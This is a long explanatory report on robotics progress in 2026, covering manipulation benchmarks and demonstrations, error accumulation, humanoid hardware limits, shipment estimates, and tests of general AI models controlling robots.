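The result is much weaker evidence about everyday use. Physical Intelligence did not try to maximise reliability, and Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He thinks each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

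In January 2026 Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, published 15 harder tasks:

- **Eggs:** catch a thrown egg, cook and plate one sunny-side up, and separate a yolk using the shell.
- **Tools:** clean up a large ketchup spill, hammer in a nail, and wind and throw a yo-yo.
- **Bedroom:** make a bed, put on a fitted sheet, and put a cover on a duvet.
- **Fingertips:** open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, and sort a hand of cards.
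- **Whole body:** carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take out the trash, and get into a car and buckle up.

Some of these tasks, such as catching an egg and hammering in a nail, require fast, dynamic movement. Holson says no task on the first list did. He also listed the tasks remaining from the first round: the self-closing push door, the dress shirt, the orange without a tool, and a stricter version of the key task in which the robot must adjust the key within one hand.

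A robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange by hand in April, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). The company also beat Physical Intelligence's time by 25% for unlocking a door and by 30% for turning a sock, and it needed 32% fewer examples for the sock. But by early September, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any task on the second list. Later that month, Figure's robots came close to completing one of them, Holson's bed-making task. They straightened pillows, spread a quilt and tucked in a hanging corner, but the task specifies two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

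### Repeating a familiar task

Physical Intelligence's Olympic robots did many tasks badly. Generalist pursued reliability on fewer tasks with GEN-1, introduced in April 2026. After training on about an hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average. The company's previous model averaged 64% on the same tasks, and a model without pretraining averaged 19%.

These averages match the three tasks for which Generalist published separate comparisons: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The company says that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs would need an even higher rate. GEN-1 is therefore evidence that a general model can become dependable at certain repetitive jobs, but not that it would be 99% reliable at any task an owner might request.

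Generalist also showed long runs without human intervention. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, packed more than 100 phones and folded more than 200 boxes. If a robot succeeds 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure and a 13% chance of completing 200. The longer runs therefore suggest either that GEN-1 succeeds more than 99% of the time or that Generalist chose its best run. In the longest run, the robot packed blocks 1,800 times, which would be almost impossible without failures at a 99% success rate. But blocks are easy to handle, and a run without intervention can include errors that the robot corrects itself, such as dropping a block and picking it up again.

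GEN-1 was also faster than earlier models, folding a box in about 12 seconds instead of 34. A factory that folds the same box all day could use such a robot even if the robot couldn't fold a different one.

### Learning from one demonstration

A household robot can't spend an hour training for every new request. In August 2026, two companies announced models that could attempt a new task after a single demonstration. The models use in-context learning, which means the demonstration is added to the model's short-term input, alongside the current camera images, without changing its parameters. Chatbots do something similar when a user gives them an example to follow.

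Generalist tested its GEN-1.5 model on ten short tasks, such as opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. Given one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. The average rose to 83% after ten small training steps on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations. The company describes the tasks as simple and says skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning.

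Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes longer tasks. After watching one video of a person doing each task, the robot potted a plant, cooked a pancake, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit. None of these tasks were in the training data, and each took up to ten minutes and involved dozens of steps. The robot made its first autonomous attempt at potting the plant 11 minutes after recording began.

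On unseen tasks, S1 succeeded at an average of 66% of steps, against 9% for a similar model that received a written instruction instead of a video. When the robot failed a step, a person intervened so that the researchers could grade the next one. The 66% therefore does not measure how often the robot finished a whole task unaided. Fine-tuning still works better when there is time for it. The model that took written instructions matched S1's score after fine-tuning on about 380 demonstrations of a task, and reached 86% with 2,000.

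S1 has made part of the February assessment out of date. Rivière and Denain's cooking task required a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which they said no system had attempted. S1 has since attempted this with one demonstration, but it has not been shown making the sandwich, pasta and salad that the task also required. Cooking therefore now seems to belong in the "significant limits in lab" grade, one step above early research. No comparable result has appeared for furniture.

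A robot might also be able to do a task without any demonstration of it. In November LiberAI (2026) tested its Liber-0 model on 60 tasks proposed by GPT-6, ten times each. Liber-0 had trained on human video and robot data, but not on robot demonstrations of these tasks. It succeeded 63.5% of the time at picking up and placing objects, 34% at other kinds of manipulation and 10.5% at the hardest group, which included long tasks. Robots are best at transferring the skill of moving objects from one place to another, and an average across tasks can hide how much worse they are at everything else.

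### How small errors add up

Errors accumulate over the steps of a long task, as they do over a policy's individual commands. If each of a task's n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and the robot cannot recover from errors, the probability of finishing the task is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
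| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An improvement in the success rate per step from 95% to 99% can look minor in a video of one step, but it cuts failures on a ten-step task from 40% to 10%. At S1's 66%, a robot that can't recover from errors would finish all ten steps less than 2% of the time.

These figures improve considerably if the robot can recover from failures, so on long tasks, noticing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose the robot notices a fraction d of its failures and can retry the step once, with the same chance of success, p, as before. Its success rate per step becomes p + (1 − p)dp. With p at 95% and d at 80%, that rate is 98.8%, which raises the chance of finishing ten steps from 60% to 89% and the chance of finishing 100 from 0.6% to 30%.

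Some mistakes, such as breaking an egg or spilling bleach, don't allow a second attempt. Errors are also not really independent. If a robot drops a glass because the glass is wet, its second grasp may fail for the same reason, and a badly stacked plate makes the next plate harder to place. But linked errors can also let a robot finish more tasks than it would if its errors were independent. A robot that does all ten steps perfectly in 95% of homes and none of them in the rest has a 95% success rate per step and still finishes 95% of its tasks, though all its failures would happen in the same few households.

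Even the longest demonstrations are short by the standards of human work. Holson's two "long horizon" tasks, taking out the trash and frying an egg, each take a person five minutes or less, whereas assembling kitchen cabinets takes hours. A robot also has to remember what it has already done. GEN-1.5 has 30 seconds of memory, and one Physical Intelligence model can cover up to 15 minutes by compressing its observations into text.

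Theophile Gervet of Genesis AI told Understanding AI that robotics companies should focus on tasks of five to ten minutes and expect general-purpose AI companies to solve longer-term planning. Understanding AI doubts that planning can be separated so cleanly from carrying out the tasks, because people often change the plan after learning something during a step. A cook who finds that the milk has gone off, for example, needs a different recipe. In a robot, the part of the system that handles the carton would have to pass that information to the part that plans the meal.

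### What independent benchmarks show

Nearly all the figures so far come from the companies that built the robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (October 2026) found almost no independent evaluation of the leading American robot models, including GEN-1.5 and S1. A language model can answer hundreds of test questions in parallel, while a robot must do tasks one at a time, usually with a reset after each. The company Pantograph needed six robots and a day and a half to complete 160 trials.

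Small numbers of trials leave a lot of uncertainty about a robot's success rate. If a robot succeeds in seven of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Simulation allows many more trials, but its results may not carry over to real robots.

The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. RoboDojo, a benchmark from a group of universities, has 42 simulated tasks. Some require precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack, and others mainly require knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model, briefly led because it did so well on the knowledge tasks, although specialised robot models were more precise. A few more precision tasks could have put a different model on top. RoboDojo now lists general and specialised models separately.

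Teams can also game a benchmark. RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare pairs of policies, and some volunteer teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*.

With those limits, benchmark scores rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks in an index. On five benchmarks that it has followed since January 2025, the best policy in August 2026 completed 25% of the tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 17% a year earlier. By late November the figure was 43%. The leading score on precision tasks also rose substantially, after a year without measurable improvement.

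Playground also calculates that the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, would outscore Physical Intelligence's π0 at odds of about 100 to one. But π0 dates from 2024, so these odds don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds. In a test with real robots, the best general AI model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing. Playground projects that this share would reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, but that pace is based on less than three months of results. At the average pace of the past two years, the share would reach only about a quarter in that time.

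As in the February assessment, AI models controlling a simulated humanoid were better at navigation than manipulation. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which nine general AI models controlled a virtual Unitree G1. All nine earned full marks for moving around a warehouse. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after the researchers told them it was fragile.

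Benchmarks for household work can produce very different results. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its 88% failure rate from Stanford's AI Index. Comparing that rate with Figure's 56% success rate doesn't measure progress, because Figure tested its own robots on three kinds of chore that it had trained them to do.

### How to read a demonstration

Most people will see videos of robots rather than benchmark results. At an event covered by Fortune (2025), one speaker pointed out that viral videos of humanoids do not show how the robot learned or whether it can work outside a controlled setting. Viewers can still learn something from a video by checking a few details.

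The most important question is whether a person was in control. "Autonomous" should mean that nobody steered or corrected the robot during the task, but companies do not always make clear whether anyone did. Some services combine autonomy with remote human control. Loki Robotics, which ran cleaning robots in offices and campuses for over six months, said that many unusual situations required teleoperation. 1X says that its Neo home robot will have basic autonomy at first and that owners can schedule a remote expert for harder chores, so a person may be controlling the robot when it unloads a dishwasher.

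Video speed is easier to check, since companies often print "1x" or "10x" on the screen. Many bedroom-tidying videos ran at up to ten times normal speed. Holson dropped his rule against sped-up footage for the second round, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to follow it. He kept the rule against cuts, which is probably more useful because an edited video can leave out every failed attempt. Figure's hour-long video of a humanoid sorting packages was unusual because it was uncut. The robot worked at about a quarter of human speed and sometimes struggled, but it recovered without a long delay.

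Resets between attempts are harder to see. A person may smooth out a shirt, return a cup to its mark or take away an object that the robot has dropped, so the robot never has to deal with its own mistakes. Twenty attempts that each start from a tidy setup are weaker evidence of reliability than twenty that each start from whatever state the previous attempt left.

Finally, the objects and the room may have been in the training data. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain took this as a sign that the robot had trained on that particular lock. By contrast, at an Nvidia conference in March 2026, Generalist's robot packed a phone into its box in an exhibition hall where the company had done no training. The task was fairly difficult, but roboticists there were most impressed by how little preparation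 it took. In older demonstrations, a change in the lighting could make a robot fail.

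## Is the hardware ready, and how many robots are in use?

Even a robot with a reliable policy needs a body that can work full shifts, month after month, at a price buyers will accept. In late 2026, humanoids could run, dance and carry light loads, but there was little evidence that they could work that long. Even so, factories were building them by the tens of thousands, mostly for shows, research, data collection and greeting visitors.

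### Hands and touch

Makers find hands the hardest part to build. On Tesla's earnings call of 21 October 2026, an engineer on the company's Optimus humanoid called the hand one of the most difficult areas of hardware, and chief executive Elon Musk agreed that it was the main issue. Musk explained that fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as human skin does (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

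Dexterity is also expensive. Each of a robot hand's independent movements, called degrees of freedom, needs its own motor, gearbox and electronics, says RJ Scaringe, chairman of the factory-robot company Mind Robotics, in KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. Every extra movement adds cost, weight and more parts that can break. *China's Humanoid Robots Aren’t Ready* (Rui, 2026) describes a hand with 38 degrees of freedom that sells for $85,000, more than many complete humanoids cost. Factories mostly attach such hands to ordinary industrial arms, so better hands may come into wide use before humanoids do.

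Touch sensors are improving faster than durability. Figure's third-generation robot, Figure 03, has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms for when its main cameras can't see, such as when it reaches into a cupboard, according to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* (2026). A spin-off of the Chinese company AgiBot sells a hand with touch sensing over its whole surface. The spin-off has made more than 15,000 hands of various kinds, City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports. But touch sensors are useful only if the policy has learned to use their readings, and the videos of people that many developers now train on contain no touch data.

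### Heat and batteries

An electric motor produces turning force by passing current through coils, and the heat in the coils rises with the square of the current. A joint that holds twice the load therefore produces about four times the heat, even if it isn't moving. Crouching is especially hard on a humanoid because the knee motors must constantly hold up the body. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University found that their humanoid's motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes of continuous use. If they ran the robot too long, it shut down and collapsed, according to Understanding AI.

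The same problem limits the Unitree G1, one of the world's most common humanoids. Reyk Knuhtsen, who covers robotics at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in July 2026 that a year or two earlier, a G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to cool for 30 to 60 minutes. After design improvements, it could work for five to 15 minutes before it had to stop for ten minutes. The share of time it can spend working has risen from about 10% to between 33% and 60%. An employer would still need two or three G1s to cover one post continuously.

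The G1 is a cheap robot with cheap parts, and it isn't clear to what extent more expensive models share the problem. Makers are trying liquid cooling, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) lists it among the advances at Beijing's humanoid half marathon in April 2026, along with hot-swappable batteries, which can be replaced without shutting the robot down. Swapping reduces the time lost to charging, but the robot still needs a person or a machine to bring the next battery.

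### Why a legged robot needs power to stand

A legged humanoid falls when its motors stop because its feet are small, most of its weight is high up, and its ankles, knees and hips fold unless motors hold them in place.

A standing humanoid robot has little time to correct a lean. In a simple model, the robot is a rigid pole with its weight concentrated at height h. If the pole starts at rest with a small lean θ₀, the lean after t seconds is θ₀ cosh(t/T), where T = √(h/g) and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 metres, T is about 0.3 seconds, so a lean of one degree grows to about 14 degrees in one second. A powered robot corrects the lean many times in that second by pushing with its ankles or taking a step. An unpowered robot can do neither, so switching a humanoid off can make it fall on someone, even though switching off is the usual way to make a machine safe.

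### Faults that take thousands of steps to appear

Short tests would have missed a fault that made some of Agility's Digit robots fall when they crouched. A circuit board flexed and a cable came loose, but only after thousands of steps, in a few robots that had worked in the field for some time. The fault was also easy to overlook because straightening the leg pushed the cable back in and the robot then worked normally, as Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI.

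Testing more robots doesn't necessarily catch faults caused by wear. A thousand robots running for an hour each are as good a test as one robot running for a thousand hours if a fault is equally likely at any moment, but a thousand new robots may all pass before wear causes a fault. The company has to run some robots for as long as customers will, and repeat at least part of the test whenever it changes a component.

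Tesla is still changing Optimus's components. The company's engineers are concerned about the reliability of its custom gears, and Musk said that before customers receive the robot, Tesla must, among other things, make sure it doesn't wear out after a month of use.

### What a humanoid costs, and what it would have to cost

Humanoid prices vary more than tenfold. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) reports that some Chinese models cost less than $6,000, while EngineAI charges about $26,600 for a basic full-sized robot and Matrix Robotics charges about $99,000 for its MATRIX-3. Morgan Stanley put the average price at $46,000 in 2025 and thinks it could fall to about $21,000 by 2050.

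An industrial humanoid typically costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan in China, according to *Embodied AI: China’s ambitious path to transform its robotics industry* (Mercator Institute for China Studies, 2026). The report cites a Guotai Securities calculation that a humanoid becomes commercially viable at 160,000 yuan. That equals the cost of employing a worker for two years at 80,000 yuan a year, so it assumes that one robot replaces one worker. But the founder of UBTECH, a leading Chinese maker, said that humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. At half the output over the same hours, the break-even price would be 80,000 yuan. Running the robot for two shifts a day would bring it back to 160,000 yuan, if its motors and batteries could sustain the longer hours.

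The purchase price has historically been well under half of what a customer spends to put a robot to work, according to Understanding AI. At a UBTECH data centre that Rui visited, each task required roughly 200 to 300 hours of human demonstration, and many of the recorded movements were unusable. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running but only one to two weeks for each copy, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Copying an installation is much cheaper than starting a new one, which favours factories with many identical stations over households with many different chores.

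### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of the number of humanoids made in 2025 range from about 13,000 to more than 20,000. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped, including 5,168 from AgiBot and 4,200 from Unitree (TechNode, *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*, 2026). IDC counted more than 18,000. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports more than 20,000 built, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

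Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree objects to AgiBot counting robots with wheels. Counts also depend on whether smaller robots are included. CGTN (2026) reported that only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 robots IDC credited to AgiBot for 2025 were full-sized. Unitree said it had shipped more than 5,500 humanoids that year, well above Omdia's initial estimate.

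Production grew quickly in 2026, though counts still differ. For the first half of the year, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide, while Counterpoint counted more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total above 38,000. In August, Counterpoint projected more than 50,000 for the year.

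The table uses Omdia's count for 2025 and Counterpoint's for 2026. The third-quarter figures for each maker are approximations calculated from market shares. The 2025 range for the American makers comes from Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). The first-half figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

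| Maker | Country | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | 5,168 | 9,700 | 4,600 |
| Unitree | China | 4,200 | Over 7,000 | 4,200 |
| UBTECH | China | 1,000 | About 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Figure, Agility, Tesla | United States | 150–500 each | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
| All makers | | About 13,000 | Over 22,000 | Over 16,000 |

Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of demand, according to Smart Analytics Global's figures in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Customers in the rest of the world accounted for fewer than 3,000 robots in those six months. Humanoids are also rare compared with conventional robots. China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, by the Mercator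 Institute's count, and 556,000 industrial robots.

### What the robots are for

Most humanoids do not do the work that their makers advertise. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, as El Diario Web reports it, translates into these approximate numbers:

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
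| Guiding and serving the public | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Smart Analytics Global reached a seemingly opposite result, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two results may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out to dance at events. Those robots earn money without doing useful labour, so Counterpoint's categories are more informative for judging what humanoids can do.

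Even the factory figures overstate how much labour the robots replace. Wang, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids built in 2025 went into real-world applications. Most of those applications were small trials that depended on government subsidies, strategic investment or partnerships between suppliers. Counterpoint found that in the third quarter of 2026, robots were working at some scale in theme parks, pharmacies and reception areas, but manufacturing and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

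### Where the main programmes stand

Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot but has not delivered any to outside customers. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Tesla announced its first production-quality robots in October 2026, made on its high-volume lines in Fremont, California. The main line there is designed to make a million robots a year, but Musk said reaching that rate would take at least a year. Tesla had not published a price or the number of robots built when Tesla Mag updated its summary in November.

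Musk aims to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. At the annual meeting on 3 December, he again said he expected a useful robot to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). The robot's hands, durability and AI still need work before then.

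Figure has built 1,000 robots and uses many for its own research. It has not disclosed how many work for customers, according to iXBT's *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель*. Figure's best-known job was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the older Figure 02 placed sheet-metal parts for welding. The robot helped make more than 30,000 cars in ten months. In June 2026 BMW announced a more varied job for Figure 03, picking parts that arrive in disorder and putting them on carts in assembly order.

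Agility plans to let Digit work outside its enclosures by making it slow or stop when someone comes close. Boston Dynamics' Atlas was in trials at the company's parent, Hyundai, in June 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* (2026). 1X aimed to put its legged Neo into homes by the end of the year, but Understanding AI expected the first home deployments of such robots to be quite limited.

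In China, Unitree sells mainly to researchers, teachers, developers and entertainers. AgiBot has a wider range of customers. It expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, and its wheeled G2 loads, unloads and assembles parts for electronics and car-component makers. UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S factory series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000, but much of the company's recent growth came from a series of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions.

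It is often hard to tell how much of this work involves teleoperation. Chris Matthieu of the camera company RealSense told AFP in an article published by TechCentral.ie that "most of the humanoids you see are being teleoperated" or else follow very specific paths and chores. The clearest examples of autonomous work are narrow jobs, such as separating good products from defective ones at an AgiBot installation or picking medicines in warehouses with Galbot robots. Public information doesn't show how much Figure relies on teleoperation. Kaplan (2026) reported in *AI startup hiring humans to oversee robots during overnight shifts* that Figure advertised in November 2026 for someone to supervise its robots and their operators overnight. Those operators might be steering robots, testing them or collecting data.

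Some humanoids may first become profitable through teleoperation. Wang expects the earliest real commercial deployments of remotely controlled humanoids to be in hazardous work and between regions with large differences in labour costs. A person in a low-wage country could do physical work in a high-wage one. Such a business could put many robots into workplaces even if their control policies did not improve.

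### Why production can outrun capability

China was already well prepared to build humanoids, because its electric-car industry makes batteries, motors and sensors that they also need. Teaching them to work is a separate problem. A factory that can make one working body can make thousands, but that doesn't solve the problem of getting robots to handle objects.

Robots with little skill also have buyers. A laboratory may want a humanoid because the software that controls it is unfinished and needs work, and an event organiser may only need a robot that can dance. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), although its customers mostly use the robots for research and entertainment. Many of China's orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies. Rui adds that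 local governments invest in robot makers and want to avoid losing public money, which pushes the makers to find paying customers early.

Developers may need large numbers of robots to make the robots capable. Tesla's cars collect data, but it has no similar fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus units that will practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. If this works, mass production will come before general skill and help to cause it, but if it fails, Tesla will have thousands of robots with limited uses.

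High production exposes more people to robots, regardless of what the robots can do. Just over half of the first-half shipments in Counterpoint's data, or about 11,600 robots, were for entertainment and public service, compared with 3,900 for factories and warehouses. A factory can put a fence around a robot, as Agility's customers do, but a theme park uses one so that visitors can come close. Many of these robots are small, which limits the harm they can do by falling, but jobs that require little skill often put robots near the public.

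By these estimates, roughly two-thirds of all the humanoids shipped by the end of September 2026 were less than nine months old, so a fault like the one in Digit's leg may not have had time to appear in them.

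## Can general AI models such as Claude and GPT control robots?

General AI models can control robots to a limited extent. By late 2026, the best ones could guide a fixed robot arm through simple tasks without fine-tuning on robot data. They could also steer a humanoid, but needed separate software to keep it balanced. They were slow and often failed to grasp things. Their progress still matters because general models improve for other reasons and might make robots more capable as a side effect, whereas developers of robot policies have to record demonstrations.

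Language models were used to direct robots before ChatGPT was released. In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, in which a language model broke a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Other software turned each step into movement. In 2023, Google trained RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), on 130,000 robot demonstrations, but its largest version could output only one to three commands a second. Later VLAs were smaller and faster. For example, Physical Intelligence's π0 takes 73 milliseconds to generate a second of movement.

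Small models store less knowledge about the world. The largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are in the trillions. A frontier model is therefore more likely to work out what to do in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it is much slower to compute how a hand should move.

### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Anthropic, compared four kinds of connection.

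| Connection | What the frontier model produces | What moves the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | One low-level command at a time, such as the force for each joint | The motors carry out each command, then the model receives new readings |
| Writing a controller | A Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | The program runs by itself, many times a second |
| Training a policy | A scoring rule, a network design and a training schedule | A new policy, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation |
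| Supervising a policy | Orders such as "walk forward", or corrections to proposed movements | A policy that other developers have already trained |

Direct control gives the model the most freedom and the most opportunities to make mistakes. A supervised walking policy accepts only speed and turning commands, but it handles balance. Such policies are widely available for commercial four-legged robots. The same model can look incompetent or useful depending on how it is connected to the robot.

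### Anthropic's tests

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies, mostly in simulation, on robots ranging from a pendulum on a cart to a humanoid. On a composite score that averages most of the tests, Claude Opus 4 got 0.115 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview got 0.389, the highest result. The score includes partial progress, so it is not a success rate. Models improved most consistently at supervising a policy and less consistently at controlling joints directly.

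The humanoid, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, was the hardest to control. No model got it to stand up from the floor, although newer Claude models were better at balancing it from a standing start. The four-legged Unitree Go2 was easier. Python programs written by the best Claude models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. In trials that started with the Go2 on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet.

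Much of the improvement on the simplest tasks came from learning between attempts. Older and newer models usually did about equally well on their first try at balancing a pendulum or keeping a pinball in the air, but newer models improved more after seeing what had gone wrong. This is useful in a simulator, which can restart after every failure, but a robot that falls down the stairs may be too damaged to try again.

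To test manipulation, the researchers used a simulated arm fixed in place and 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The model chose each movement of the gripper and then received new images and force readings. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts. Understanding Robots reports that MolmoAct, a VLA already familiar with these tasks, scored 86%.

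A simple pointing tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 completions in 50 attempts). The tool placed a small red X on the gripper camera's image, and the model could move the X to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. Depth maps and coloured outlines of objects had little effect, even though they contain similar information. The models could evidently work out roughly what to do with the plate but were poor at locating it precisely.

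The same weakness appeared when models steered a walking robot. Across eleven simulated navigation tasks, Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 at its best setting. A compass reading helped every model, because the models tended to lose track of the robot's position and direction. With practice, models could plan a route through an L-shaped hallway from a map, but on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

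Berman and colleagues also tested models on a real Go2 in their office. They asked models to walk it once around a circuit of corridors using only its camera, and every model failed. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, while others misjudged a turn and went the wrong way. In another run, Opus 4.6 detected a small bin, judged it to be safely to the left, and walked the robot into it. The robot dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it. Grok 4.1 Fast, told to find a table, detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot rushing towards the door.

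### When a frontier model supervises a robot policy

The researchers then let the models supervise MolmoAct. The VLA proposed each movement of the arm, and the frontier model could accept, change or replace it. Every frontier model did much better this way than by controlling the arm directly, but still worse than MolmoAct alone. The models overruled movements that would have worked. Mythos Preview did this often enough to finish behind two older Claude models, although it was better than them at direct control.

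The result was different on three new tasks, which the researchers had chosen because MolmoAct scored zero on them. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 achieved a few successes, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share. Supervision could only help on these tasks, and each model had just 36 attempts. Even so, the result suggests that it makes sense for the frontier model to take over when the robot policy can't do a task. Recognising when to take over is difficult. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on the tasks it couldn't do as on the tasks it could.

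Testing only direct control can therefore understate a frontier model's physical abilities. Mythos Preview would seem almost harmless with a robot arm in such a test, but someone who connected it to a competent policy, or just added the pointing tool, would have a much more capable system.

### The speed gap

Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time requires about 83 decisions a second. Without extended reasoning, the models made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, so they would have to be about 200 to 400 times faster, or eight to nine doublings in speed. The researchers paused the simulator while the models computed, so the poor balancing results show how a much faster model might perform.

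The simple pole model of a falling humanoid shows why the delay would make the robot fall. In 12 milliseconds, a lean grows by less than 0.1%, which is easy to correct. In 2.5 seconds, it would grow almost 2,000-fold if the robot did not hit the ground first. Starting from a one-degree lean, the robot would hit the ground in about 1.6 seconds, before even the fastest of these AI models had made its next decision.

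More capable models are not necessarily faster. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision when it controlled a simulated robot directly in an Nvidia test. The set-up differed from Anthropic's, so the figures do not show that models became slower, but GPT-6 Astra was still about 1,500 times too slow for balancing.

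The speed gap rules out only direct control of balance. A frontier model can spend minutes writing a controller that then runs at full speed, or it can send a command to a walking policy every few seconds. People similarly decide where to walk and leave their balance to faster reflexes.

A fixed arm does not need such quick decisions because it is bolted down and can hold its position while it waits. A late command usually just makes the task take longer, so Berman and colleagues did not pause the simulator in their arm tests. They consider it already plausible for a frontier model to control a stationary arm in laboratories and light manufacturing.

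The waiting can still make a task much slower. In August 2026 the evaluation company Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block in a bowl covered by a piece of paper, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model. Some arm tasks also require faster reactions. A glass that starts to slip will reach the floor in under a second, and a person may put a hand in the arm's path between two decisions.

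### Setting up an unfamiliar robot

Before a model can control a robot, someone has to connect it to the robot's sensors and motors. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) measured how much of this work Claude could do. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to program a four-legged robot to retrieve a beach ball. The team that could use Claude got more done and worked faster. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

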